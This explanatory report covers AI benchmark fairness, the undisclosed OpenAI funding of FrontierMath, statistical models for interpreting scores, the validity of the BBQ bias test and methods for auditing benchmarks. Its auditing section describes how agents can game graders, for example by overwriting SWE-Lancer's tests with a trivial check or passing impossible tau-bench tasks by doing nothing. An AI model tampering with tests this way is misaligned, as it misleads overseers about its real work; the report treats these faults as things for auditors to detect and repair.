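Token limits matter most for models that reason at length. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, a model must submit its answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the conversation ends at one million. A model that would have found the answer with more tokens gets no credit.

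Applying the same scoring rule to every model can still favour some of them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a problem with "steerability", a score for how well agents respond to correction. Until September 2026, the score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user pointed it out. Suppose one model makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 16, while another makes five and fixes three. The first would have scored 80% and the second 60%, although the second made far fewer mistakes and left fewer unfixed. Arena then began scoring every turn it can judge. Two weeks later it corrected a similar fault in its score for command-line use, and many models' scores shifted.

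The AAIMES Network's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators, distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how evaluators mark them. Evaluators should always mark answers the same way for every model, but whether the prompts and other settings should also be the same depends on the purpose of the test.

Testing models with identical settings shows how they compare under those settings, which is useful to a company that plans to put the winner into an existing product without changing the prompt or tools. But a prompt written for one model may work badly with another, so the result may not show which is more capable. To find out what each model can do, testers need to look for the settings that suit it best. This matters when testing whether a model could carry out a dangerous task, since a determined user would also look for those settings.

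When each model is tested at its best settings, its score partly reflects the skill and effort of the person who chose them. A developer knows its own model better than an outsider does, and may try dozens of prompts. Reporting only the best result then creates the same selection effect as on Arena. For a model with a true score of 70% on a 100-question test, the standard deviation of the scores (s) could be as much as 4.6 percentage points, so the best of 20 equally good prompts could score 8 or 9 points too high. The inflation would be smaller if the model tended to miss the same questions whichever prompt was used.

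The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to choose settings using one part of the test, typically 70–80% of the items, and calculate the final score from the rest. This removes the inflation but leaves few questions for the final score. With 25 questions and a score near 70%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so the method works much better for large tests.

Another option is to give each model the same budget. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems the same 68 unsolved mathematical problems and $300 for each. But the same amount of money can buy different amounts of reasoning. At $10 per million tokens, $300 buys 30 million tokens, while at $30 it buys 10 million. An equal token limit avoids this but ignores price. A dollar limit makes more sense for a buyer, and a token limit for a researcher who wants to know how efficiently models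 reason.

A leaderboard could publish two results for each model, one with a common harness and one with the developer's preferred set-up, and use the same grader for both. Arena already labels some coding entries, such as "gpt-5.5-xhigh (codex-harness)", so that readers can see what was tested.

### Who paid for FrontierMath?

The research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had funded it. OpenAI's role became public only around the launch of its model o3, which set a record on the benchmark.

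Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems, still being finalised, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement or share the problems with others. It asked for permission to disclose before the November announcement and received it before the o3 launch. Even then, it did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

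Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI acknowledges that its contract allowed it to tell them an AI company was sponsoring the project. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called the inconsistent communication a mistake and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

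Besiroglu also described the held-out problems as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch AI later said that OpenAI would receive the questions. The economist Paul Romer objected to this arrangement in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, arguing that a proper test would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance.

OpenAI could have kept its promise and still had an advantage. A developer with the questions can see which areas of mathematics to work on, and one with the solutions can measure its progress privately as often as it likes. It can also check whether a model's answer was marked wrong because of an error in the answer key, whereas a rival without the solutions would see only a lower score. This matters for FrontierMath because the June 2026 revision corrected or removed 147 of its 350 problems.

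Epoch AI now discloses much more. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch AI has also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

Epoch AI has used a different arrangement for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems. According to its *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the sole owner, and anyone can buy access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions. At the launch in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. A developer with a verifier can make thousands of attempts and see at once which ones pass. Although every developer may buy this advantage, they don't yet all have it. This matters more for comparing developers than for finding out whether AI can solve a problem, because a correct solution is new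 mathematics however many attempts it took.

### What a conflict-of-interest statement should contain

A sentence such as "This project is supported by OpenAI" names the funder but not what the funder received in return. A fuller statement for the original FrontierMath might have looked like this.

| What readers need to know | Entry for the original FrontierMath |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | OpenAI; Nat Friedman funded a pilot |
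| Who owns the items? | OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned |
| Who can see the questions and answers? | OpenAI can see both, except for the solutions to 50 planned problems |
| What may they do with them? | OpenAI has agreed verbally not to train on them |
| Who can restrict publication? | Epoch AI can publish results for any model, but needs permission to share problems or disclose OpenAI's role |
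| What did contributors know? | Many did not know that OpenAI was involved |
| Are there other ties to developers being tested? | A joint report with Google DeepMind |

The statement should appear beside the scores from the first day and carry a date, so that readers can see when an arrangement changed. A benchmark's creator should refuse any contract that forbids disclosing the funder, because it would make such a statement impossible.

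The last row would be much longer for Arena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the service's customers. Arena therefore has a financial reason to keep these companies happy when it decides how many private tests to allow, though this doesn't show that it adjusts scores for them. Readers would want to know how much each ranked developer pays and whether paying customers get more tests or data.

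Some organisations also limit the conflict of interest itself. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it accepts no more than 10% of its annual revenue from for-profit AI developers and keeps the right to publish insights that don't disclose confidential information. Arena could hardly adopt such a cap without changing its business, so it has a greater need for rules that leave little room for discretion.

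### Rules for a fair leaderboard

Every developer should have the same limit on how many variants it can test at once and in total for each release. A limit of three at a time would still let a developer test 27 in nine rounds. Cutting the total from 27 variants to three reduces the average score inflation after 1,000 votes from 22 points to 9. Letting everyone submit as many variants as the system can handle favours companies with many variants to submit, even though the same rule applies to all.

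The leaderboard should also publish every entry. Developers may reasonably object that this would reveal unreleased products, but the operator could delay publication until the model is released, or for a fixed period if the developer abandons it. In the meantime, the operator could list the number of variants tested beside the winner's score, and calculate that score only from votes cast after release.

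Each entry needs to specify the exact model version, harness, prompt, token or dollar limit, number of attempts, company serving the model and date of the run. A product name isn't enough, because a developer can switch the model behind it without notice. When the operator changes the grader, it should rescore old entries where the records allow, mark the others as not comparable and keep the previous scores available.

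Before withdrawing a model, the operator should give the developer notice and a reason, and leave the final score visible with a date. Arena says it reweights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores, but reweighting can't make up for battles that never took place. If a model is withdrawn in March and users start asking harder questions in April, its old score reflects only the easier ones, and a reader comparing it with a newer model needs to know that.

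## Can a benchmark score be explained?

Even a leaderboard that treats every developer equally can publish scores that readers can't interpret. Someone who sees that a model scored 71% might wonder why the grader rejected a particular answer, why the model got 71% rather than 85%, or how well the score reflects the ability the benchmark is named after. The grader's records can show why it rejected an answer, but explaining the total requires results for every item. To find out how well the score reflects the ability, researchers have to compare the benchmark with other tests or with how models perform in real use.

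### Why did the grader reject this answer?

How much a reader can find out about a score depends on the kind of grader. The examples in this table come from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter that lists 84 benchmarks and their grading methods.

| Grader | Example | Available reason for a lost mark | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | MMLU-Pro | The reply differs from the answer key | Rejecting a correct answer in another format |
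| Program tests | BigCodeBench | The test that failed | Passing a faulty program because no test covers the fault |
| Human marker | FinanceBench | The marker's notes, or the points lost on a rubric | Two markers applying the same rule differently |
| Judge model | AlpacaEval | The judge's written explanation, if it gives one | Favouring an answer for its position, length or style |

Explaining a mark doesn't always justify it. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a grader that rejects "4.00" because the answer key lists "4". Anyone with the record can see why the grader rejected the answer and that it was wrong to do so.

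Failures on program tests are easier to explain than passes. Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and its program starts the running maximum at zero. The program works for any list with a positive number but returns zero for a list of negative numbers. If every test uses positive numbers, the program passes, and the log shows only that no test found a fault. EvalPlus adds tests to two older programming benchmarks for this reason. Comparing results on the original and enlarged sets of tests shows which programs passed only because the original tests missed their faults.

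A human marker's rubric for a contract summary might give one point for naming both parties, one for the price and two for explaining how either side can end the agreement. A reader can see where the summary lost points, but not why the marker gave the explanation one point instead of two. If a second person marks a sample of the same answers, comparing the two sets of scores shows how much they depend on the marker.

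### Can a judge model explain its marks?

Some judge models are given easy tasks. For example, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used gpt-4o-mini to read which letter a model had chosen on multiple-choice questions, and a person can check that in seconds. But on AlpacaEval, the judge decides which of two free-text replies is better, and there is no answer key to check that decision against.

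The 2023 MT-Bench paper tested language-model judges for three biases: a preference for the answer shown first, for longer answers, and for the judge's own answers. Results that old may not apply to current judges. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most of the findings had weakened substantially or no longer held within 15 months of publication. A benchmark's creators therefore need to measure the biases of the judge they use, and measure them again when they replace it.

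The usual evidence for a judge is that it agrees with people, but a high rate of agreement can hide a bias. Suppose two models each write 100 replies, and human markers pass 70 from each. The judge wrongly fails ten good replies from the first model and wrongly passes ten bad ones from the second. It agrees with people on 180 of 200 replies, or 90%, yet gives the first model 60% and the second 80%. If each kind of error had been split evenly between the models, both would have scored 70%. Creators should report agreement separately for each model, or at least for each style of answer.

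A large comparison of benchmarks suggests that using a judge model to mark answers can affect rankings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether two benchmarks both used a judge model predicted similar rankings better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. For instance, one multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests marked by a judge model.

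The study doesn't establish that the judges were biased. Benchmarks with judges also ask for open-ended replies, and some models may be better at writing those. Having people re-mark a sample of the replies would help separate the two explanations. According to the newsletter AI Evaluation (2026), new methods estimate how reliable each judge is and add that uncertainty to the rankings.

Unlike a string match, a judge can also write out reasons for its mark, but these are more text from the same model, not a record of what produced the mark. A reason written after the mark can't have influenced it. A reason written first may have, but it can still leave out something that mattered more.

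Researchers can test a judge's stated reason by changing something that should be irrelevant. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers and says each time that the winner is "more accurate". The researchers swap the order of the answers, and the judge picks a different winner in 15 pairs, again citing accuracy. The answers haven't changed, so accuracy can't explain those 15 verdicts. Some of the changes could be random, so the researchers should also repeat the comparisons without swapping. They could test the effect of length in the same way, by padding an answer with harmless repetition. Tests like these can show that an explanation is wrong or incomplete, but not that it is complete, because there is always another feature that nobody thought to vary.

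### Why did the model get this total?

Every benchmark score is calculated from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item and a mark in each cell. Leaderboards usually publish only the average of each row. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the individual marks too.

With the result for each question and the model's replies, a reviewer can do an error analysis, which Bean and colleagues recommend for every benchmark. Suppose a model gets 71 of 100 mathematics problems right. The reviewer reads the other 29 replies and finds 12 with the wrong method, eight with arithmetic slips, five that hit the token limit, and four that were correct but in a format the grader rejected. The model therefore solved 75 problems, and might have solved up to 80 with a higher token limit. A buyer who plans to give the model a calculator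 can mostly ignore the arithmetic slips, but one who needs sound methods should worry about the 12 replies that used the wrong one.

Columns can be revealing as well. If strong models fail an item that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong.

Models are sometimes scored on different sets of problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's table for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that grows over time, is 88.8% full. The newest models attempted all 1,055 problems, but some older ones attempted only 713 or 880. If the later problems are harder, a simple average gives the older models an unfair advantage. To compare the models fairly, an analyst needs to separate each model's ability from the difficulty of the problems it attempted.

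### Ability and difficulty

The simplest way to separate them is the Rasch model, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* describes in detail. It gives each AI model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, β, on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of a right answer is 50%. The chance rises towards 100% as ability increases above difficulty and falls towards zero as ability drops below it. The example below applies the equation to two models and three items.

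| | Easy item (β = −1) | Medium item (β = 1) | Hard item (β = 3) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 1) | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| Model B (θ = 2) | 95% | 73% | 27% | 65% |

If model A had attempted only the easy and medium items, its expected score would be 69%, higher than model B's 65% on all three. B's estimated ability would still be higher, because the equation accounts for the hard item that A skipped. B's odds of success are 2.7 times A's on every item.

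A single total is a fair summary if the equation holds, because the number of right answers then contains all the information the results provide about a model's ability, regardless of which answers were right. The equation doesn't hold for a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding, since a single ability figure can't explain why it beats a rival on some items and loses on others.

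Analysts can check the equation more directly for AI than for people. A pupil usually answers each question only once, so nobody can observe the pupil's chance of getting it right. A model can answer the same question 50 times, and an analyst can compare its success rate with the equation's prediction.

### Accuracy on these questions and on similar ones

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply a broader family of models, generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Like the Rasch model, a GLMM can subtract a question's difficulty from ability. "Generalized" means a curve turns the difference into a probability, and "mixed" means the analyst treats some quantities, here the question difficulties, as random draws from a larger population.

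That larger population matters because a score can be used to measure two things. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind that the creators might have used.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions and always gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and running the test again would add no information. But a new set of 100 similar questions might contain more or fewer of the kind it fails, so its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on such questions in general, is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

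The other model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, so the questions it gets right vary from run to run. After a single run, its benchmark accuracy is also uncertain by about 8 points. Ten runs reduce that uncertainty to 2.5 points, and because all the questions are equally hard for this model, the estimate of its generalized accuracy becomes just as precise. The tester therefore needs more questions for the first model and more runs for the second.

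Real benchmarks contain milder versions of both cases. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, the models answered the same question more consistently, but their results varied more from one question to another. On the logic task, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. A buyer who saw only the two scores could not tell that the models had different weaknesses on each task.

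The distinction also affects which developers can claim to be ahead. Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully say that its model beat another on GPQA-Diamond without good evidence that it would do so on a new set of similar questions. The usual standard error formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives confidence intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

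When the GLMM suited the data, it gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions, although analysts can check some of them.

The hardest assumption to check is that a benchmark's questions are a sample from a larger population of "similar questions". GPQA's questions were not drawn at random from a list of every possible graduate science question, so that population exists only in the analysis. Contamination is also a problem, because if a model has memorised the public questions, its benchmark accuracy correctly describes its performance on them, but the estimate for unseen questions will be too high, however narrow the interval.

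The GLMM also estimates how hard each question was. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially difficult for the 22 models, which could partly explain a low total score. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

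### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

An analyst can see from an estimated difficulty that a question is hard, but not why. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a method called ADeLe that rates each question on 18 scales before any model attempts it. Eleven scales are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top category for levels of 5 and above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

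The researchers had GPT-4o rate how much of each ability 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks demand, then ran 15 models on the questions. To measure a model's ability, they plotted its success rate against the level of that ability demanded, using only questions that demand no other ability at a higher level. The model's score for the ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

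This measure depends less on the mix of questions than a percentage does. Llama answered 62% of the relevant science questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would lower that figure to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. A similar effect may explain some of the conflicting reports about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

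The ratings also show what a benchmark requires of a model. The Civil Service Examination questions, which are meant to test logical reasoning, also make substantial demands on most of the other scales, so a model could fail them for lack of knowledge. TimeQA and two other tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

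These findings depend on the accuracy of GPT-4o's ratings. Five people rated a sample of questions and agreed on a level for each, and GPT-4o's ratings scored an average of 0.86 against theirs, where 1 is perfect. Zhou and colleagues call this figure an index of agreement in one place and a rank correlation in another. If it is a rank correlation, it could be perfect even if GPT-4o rated every question one level too high.

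The strongest evidence for the method is that its ratings predict results. For each model, the researchers trained a small program to estimate, from the ratings alone, how likely the model was to get a question right. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a program gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure; random guessing would score 0.5. The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. On new tasks they beat a large language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions, and on familiar tasks they matched it.

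Microsoft's announcement of the version published in *Nature* in 2026 gives the accuracy of the predictions as about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This looks like a misreading of the AUROC, which in the 2025 version was 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. An AUROC isn't a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success would already have been right 71% of the time.

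The 15 models are old, and the best of them still succeeded fairly often at the highest level. Researchers would need harder questions to find the level at which current models succeed half the time. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, is another method for checking, question by question, which capabilities a benchmark measures.

### Does BBQ measure bias?

Even a well-explained total score may be weak evidence of the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that researchers were treating a few popular tests as measures of general ability. They compare this to a *Sesame Street* children's story in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has rooms for only a few arbitrary categories. The door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.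 They argue that ImageNet and GLUE can't represent all of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" either, because any test is finite and made in a particular context.

Claiming less may not solve the problem. BBQ, the stereotype test, has a fairly narrow claim, yet Desai and colleagues found evidence that its accuracy score may reflect something other than bias. In one of their examples, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might say John because it is biased or just because it reasons badly.

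Three imaginary models show how the two get mixed up. Each answers 1,000 ambiguous BBQ questions, and the bias score uses the formula from the BBQ paper.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that fit the stereotype | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased but careless | 300 | 150 | 70% | 0% |
| Biased but good at spotting unanswerable questions | 20 | 20 | 98% | 2% |
| Always answers "cannot tell" | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

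The biased model's accuracy is 28 points higher than the unbiased model's. The bias score ranks the two correctly, but only narrowly, because its formula multiplies the result by the share of wrong answers. Yet all 20 of the biased model's mistakes fit the stereotype, which would happen about once in a million times if it were choosing at random. The biased model's 2% score is reasonable for a reader who wants to know how often it gives a stereotyped answer to such questions, but it doesn't show how strongly the model favors the stereotype when it guesses.

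The third model would get every disambiguated question wrong, since those questions do have an answer. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which describes a Filipino version of the test, treats high accuracy on them as a sign of good comprehension. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) calls BBQ the most suitable benchmark for its purposes but leaves these questions out to focus on "inherent bias", so it loses a useful check on models that always decline to answer.

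Desai and colleagues tested the problem with real models. If BBQ measures bias, it should rank models much as other bias tests do. Instead, its accuracy ranking was closer to those of reasoning tests. On average, its correlations with reasoning tests were 0.15 stronger than those with bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). An earlier analysis had given them reason to look for this, because it also grouped BBQ with reasoning tests.

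The same check supports some benchmarks' labels. OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, fitted its own label far better than any of the alternatives. The check did not support the label of a fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection. This test asks models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 from details such as race, gender and education, and penalises differences between groups. Its rankings were more strongly related to those of knowledge tests, but models that did better on knowledge tests tended to do worse on this one, perhaps because a model that knows more about real inequality predicts larger gaps.

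There are two reasons to be careful about the BBQ result. The bias tests often disagreed, so BBQ's poor match with the others is weak evidence against it, and it might even be the best of the group. Researchers who use different tests may also mean different things by bias. Model rankings on BBQ's gender questions were closer to those on its race questions than to those on another benchmark's gender questions, so the design of the test seemed to matter more than its subject.

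The reasoning label is also uncertain. Reasoning tests ranked models much as knowledge tests did, and Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for general ability, so BBQ accuracy may reflect a model's overall capability rather than its reasoning in particular. Although it is still unclear exactly what BBQ accuracy measures, a high score alone is not good evidence of low bias. This is a practical problem because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

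A result described as a BBQ score may also come from a small part of the test. The researchers who used gpt-4o-mini to read letters drew 200 questions at random. Their sample contained 51 questions on combinations of race and gender, three on disability, two on religion and none on sexual orientation. A sample of that size may be enough for a rough overall figure, but two questions on religion are too few to judge how a model treats religious minorities.

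*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. A BBQ score doesn't match a claim about fair hiring, for example. A company could support that claim by giving the model applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing its decisions.

### Behaviour and inner workings

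All of these methods describe what models do without examining their internal workings. Suppose an error analysis shows that a model usually fails problems with more than five steps. The model might fail to carry intermediate results forward, its training data might have included few long problems, or its training might have rewarded short answers. Each cause could produce the same pattern of right and wrong answers. To tell them apart, researchers would have to run further experiments, such as supplying the intermediate results, or study the activity inside the network.

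Zhou and colleagues say that their ability profiles allow causal explanations. They give the example of a model that fails a question demanding level 4 because its ability is only 2. But they calculated that ability from the model's earlier successes and failures, so this explanation is closer to restating that the model usually fails such questions than to explaining what went wrong. That can be enough for a buyer who needs to know which tasks to avoid giving the model, but an engineer who wants to fix the fault needs to know more.

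BBQ has the same limit. A model may answer "cannot tell" because stereotypes have little influence on it, or because it has learned to give that answer to this kind of question, while stereotypes still affect its answers elsewhere. Either model gets full marks on the ambiguous questions, and the difference might appear only when an employer asks for a ranking of ten applicants and "cannot tell" is not an option.

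## How is a benchmark audited, and who checks the auditors?

A benchmark audit systematically checks a benchmark's items, grader, documentation or results against stated criteria. BetterBench mostly assessed the material that comes with a benchmark. A fuller audit also tests whether the questions and marking work as intended, because a score can't be explained properly if the marks behind it are wrong.

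The auditor first establishes which claim the score has to support. The auditor then inspects a sample of items, tests the grader on answers that clearly deserve a pass or a fail, looks for contamination, and reruns some published results. The auditor publishes the corrections, and the benchmark's maintainers release a new version.

### Which claim must the score support?

An item that is fine for testing one claim may be useless for testing another. Suppose a company says its model can diagnose patients as they arrive at an emergency department. The benchmark's case descriptions may emphasise the symptoms that turned out to matter if somebody wrote them after the diagnosis. A proofreader who checked only the answer key would miss this problem. According to *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), benchmark-style case text made diagnosis 11 to 20 percentage points easier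 than a reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival. That gap comes from one source of patient data and may differ elsewhere.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity in agent benchmarks. A benchmark has task validity if all agents with the ability it tests, and only those, can complete the task. It has outcome validity if the grader passes an agent when it has completed the task and fails it otherwise.

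### What six faulty items in a hundred mean

If an auditor picks 100 items at random from a benchmark of 1,000 and finds six faulty, the best estimate for the whole benchmark is 60 faulty items, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 30 to 120.

If model A has passed 820 items and model B 800, A's two-point lead comes to 20 items, which is fewer than even the low estimate of faulty items. Whether A stays ahead depends on which model gained from the faults. The table shows both scores with an assumed 60 faulty items removed.

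| Faulty items A passed | Faulty items B passed | A on the other 940 | B on the other 940 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 84.0% | 81.9% | A by 2.1 points |
| 40 | 20 | 83.0% | 83.0% | None |
| 50 | 10 | 81.9% | 84.0% | B by 2.1 points |

If the faults affect both models alike, the true result will be close to the top row. The bottom row would probably require a fault that favours one model, such as a grader that rejects the other's usual number format. Such faults do occur. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score on GSM8K to the second-highest after the benchmark was revised.

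Six faulty items are too few to show which row applies, but the auditor doesn't have to read all 1,000 items. Items on which both models got the same mark don't contribute to the lead. If A alone passed 70 items and B alone passed 50, the auditor can start with those 120. Checking some of the items both models failed would also help, in case one of the models deserved a pass.

To be reasonably confident that fewer than 2% of the items are faulty, an auditor would have to check about 150 random items and find nothing wrong.

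### Using models' results to find suspect items

Reading random items is a slow way to find faults if most items are sound. Truong and colleagues instead use the pattern of right and wrong answers to decide which items people should read first. If a total score is a fair summary of ability, as in the Rasch model, models that do well overall should be more likely to pass each item.

Suppose 40 models have high total scores on a benchmark and 40 have low ones. On a sound item, 34 of the strong models and 18 of the weak ones might answer correctly, giving a correlation of 0.42 between being strong and passing. If the answer key is wrong, perhaps only 12 strong models and 28 weak ones match it, and the correlation is −0.40. A negative correlation is a reason to check the item.

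The researchers tried three statistics of this kind. One compares each item with the total score, and the other two compare it with the other items. They tested all three on GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had labelled 88 of 997 questions invalid. The statistics found these questions faster than simpler methods, but each missed some.

The researchers then used one of the statistics, an item's average correlation with the other items, to pick the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark with the highest hit rate, reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50, or 84%. If 6% of a benchmark's items were faulty, a random 50 would contain about three faulty items. The 84% is the best of nine results and covers only the most suspicious items, so it doesn't show how much of any benchmark is faulty.

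The confirmed faults varied widely. One GSM8K question asks for a total price, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, software that read the questions from an image misread a seven as a three, which removed the correct option. A safety prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that misunderstood and wrote about actual birds scored higher.

The method can't detect a fault that makes every model fail an item, because such an item has no correlation with anything. It may also flag a sound item because that item tests a different skill from the others. The researchers recommend using results from 60 to 80 models and at least ten organisations, which a new or expensive benchmark is unlikely to have.

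A language model can do some of the reading. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, of which people judged about 30 invalid. About 28 of those had grading faults, which a reviewer can find only by looking at models' replies as well as the questions. They report that o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the questions it flagged were invalid. That can't be quite right for a single pass, because with 30 invalid questions, wrongly flagging even one valid question would reduce precision to 97%. The figure may be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly.

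### Testing the grader

To test a grader, the auditor needs answers whose correct mark is beyond dispute. These should include a correct solution, the same solution written differently, an empty reply, and a reply that lists every possible answer. For agents, the auditor should also try a shortcut and an attempt to tamper with the tests. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, December 2026), a guide to agent benchmarks, includes such control submissions, along with pilot studies of human and model judges. It also calls for hardening the test environment against attack, for tasks that domain experts write or specify, and for diagnostic results as well as an average.

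Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. When they applied it to ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. They then measured how far particular faults could distort the scores. The table also includes an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which they used to show how a team can repair such faults.

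| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | Doing nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Programming jobs | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Fast code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
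| WebArena | Using websites | The grader accepts irrelevant extra text and some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Using a web browser | Websites have changed since the benchmark came out | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | Attacking web applications | The word SLEEP in a database log counts as a successful attack | 32.5 points too high |

SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected ZIP file. But an agent could list the file's contents and overwrite them without the password, for example with a test that checks only whether 1 equals 1.

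These figures measure different things. The 38 points on τ-bench are what an agent could earn by doing nothing, which is more than the 35% total scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent that recognises an impossible request earns the same marks fairly, so the figure can't simply be subtracted from its score. The KernelBench figure is stronger evidence of real inflation, because the researchers re-examined code that an AI system had produced. The OSWorld figure matches the share of tasks that had broken, 13 of 46, so it seems to rest on the assumption that the agent would otherwise have solved all 13.

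A benchmark can be tested before it is released. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide from Hugging Face, uses a task in which an agent measures defects in graphene, a form of carbon, by fitting curves to the peaks in a spectrum and reporting a ratio. According to a Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a script that only read off the heights of the peaks got the ratio right on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide adds a check on the fitted values. The summary also reports that 11 of 13 failures by the model gpt-oss-120b had no results file, which the score alone would not have shown.

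### Contamination, reruns and corrections

One check for contamination is to give a model part of an item and see whether it can supply the rest. Another is to compare its results on items that closely resemble its training data with its results on items that don't. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study of two older programming tests that found a gap of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap could arise because familiar kinds of problem are also easier. Without access to the training data, an outsider can hardly prove that a model was not trained on an item, though they can often show that it was.

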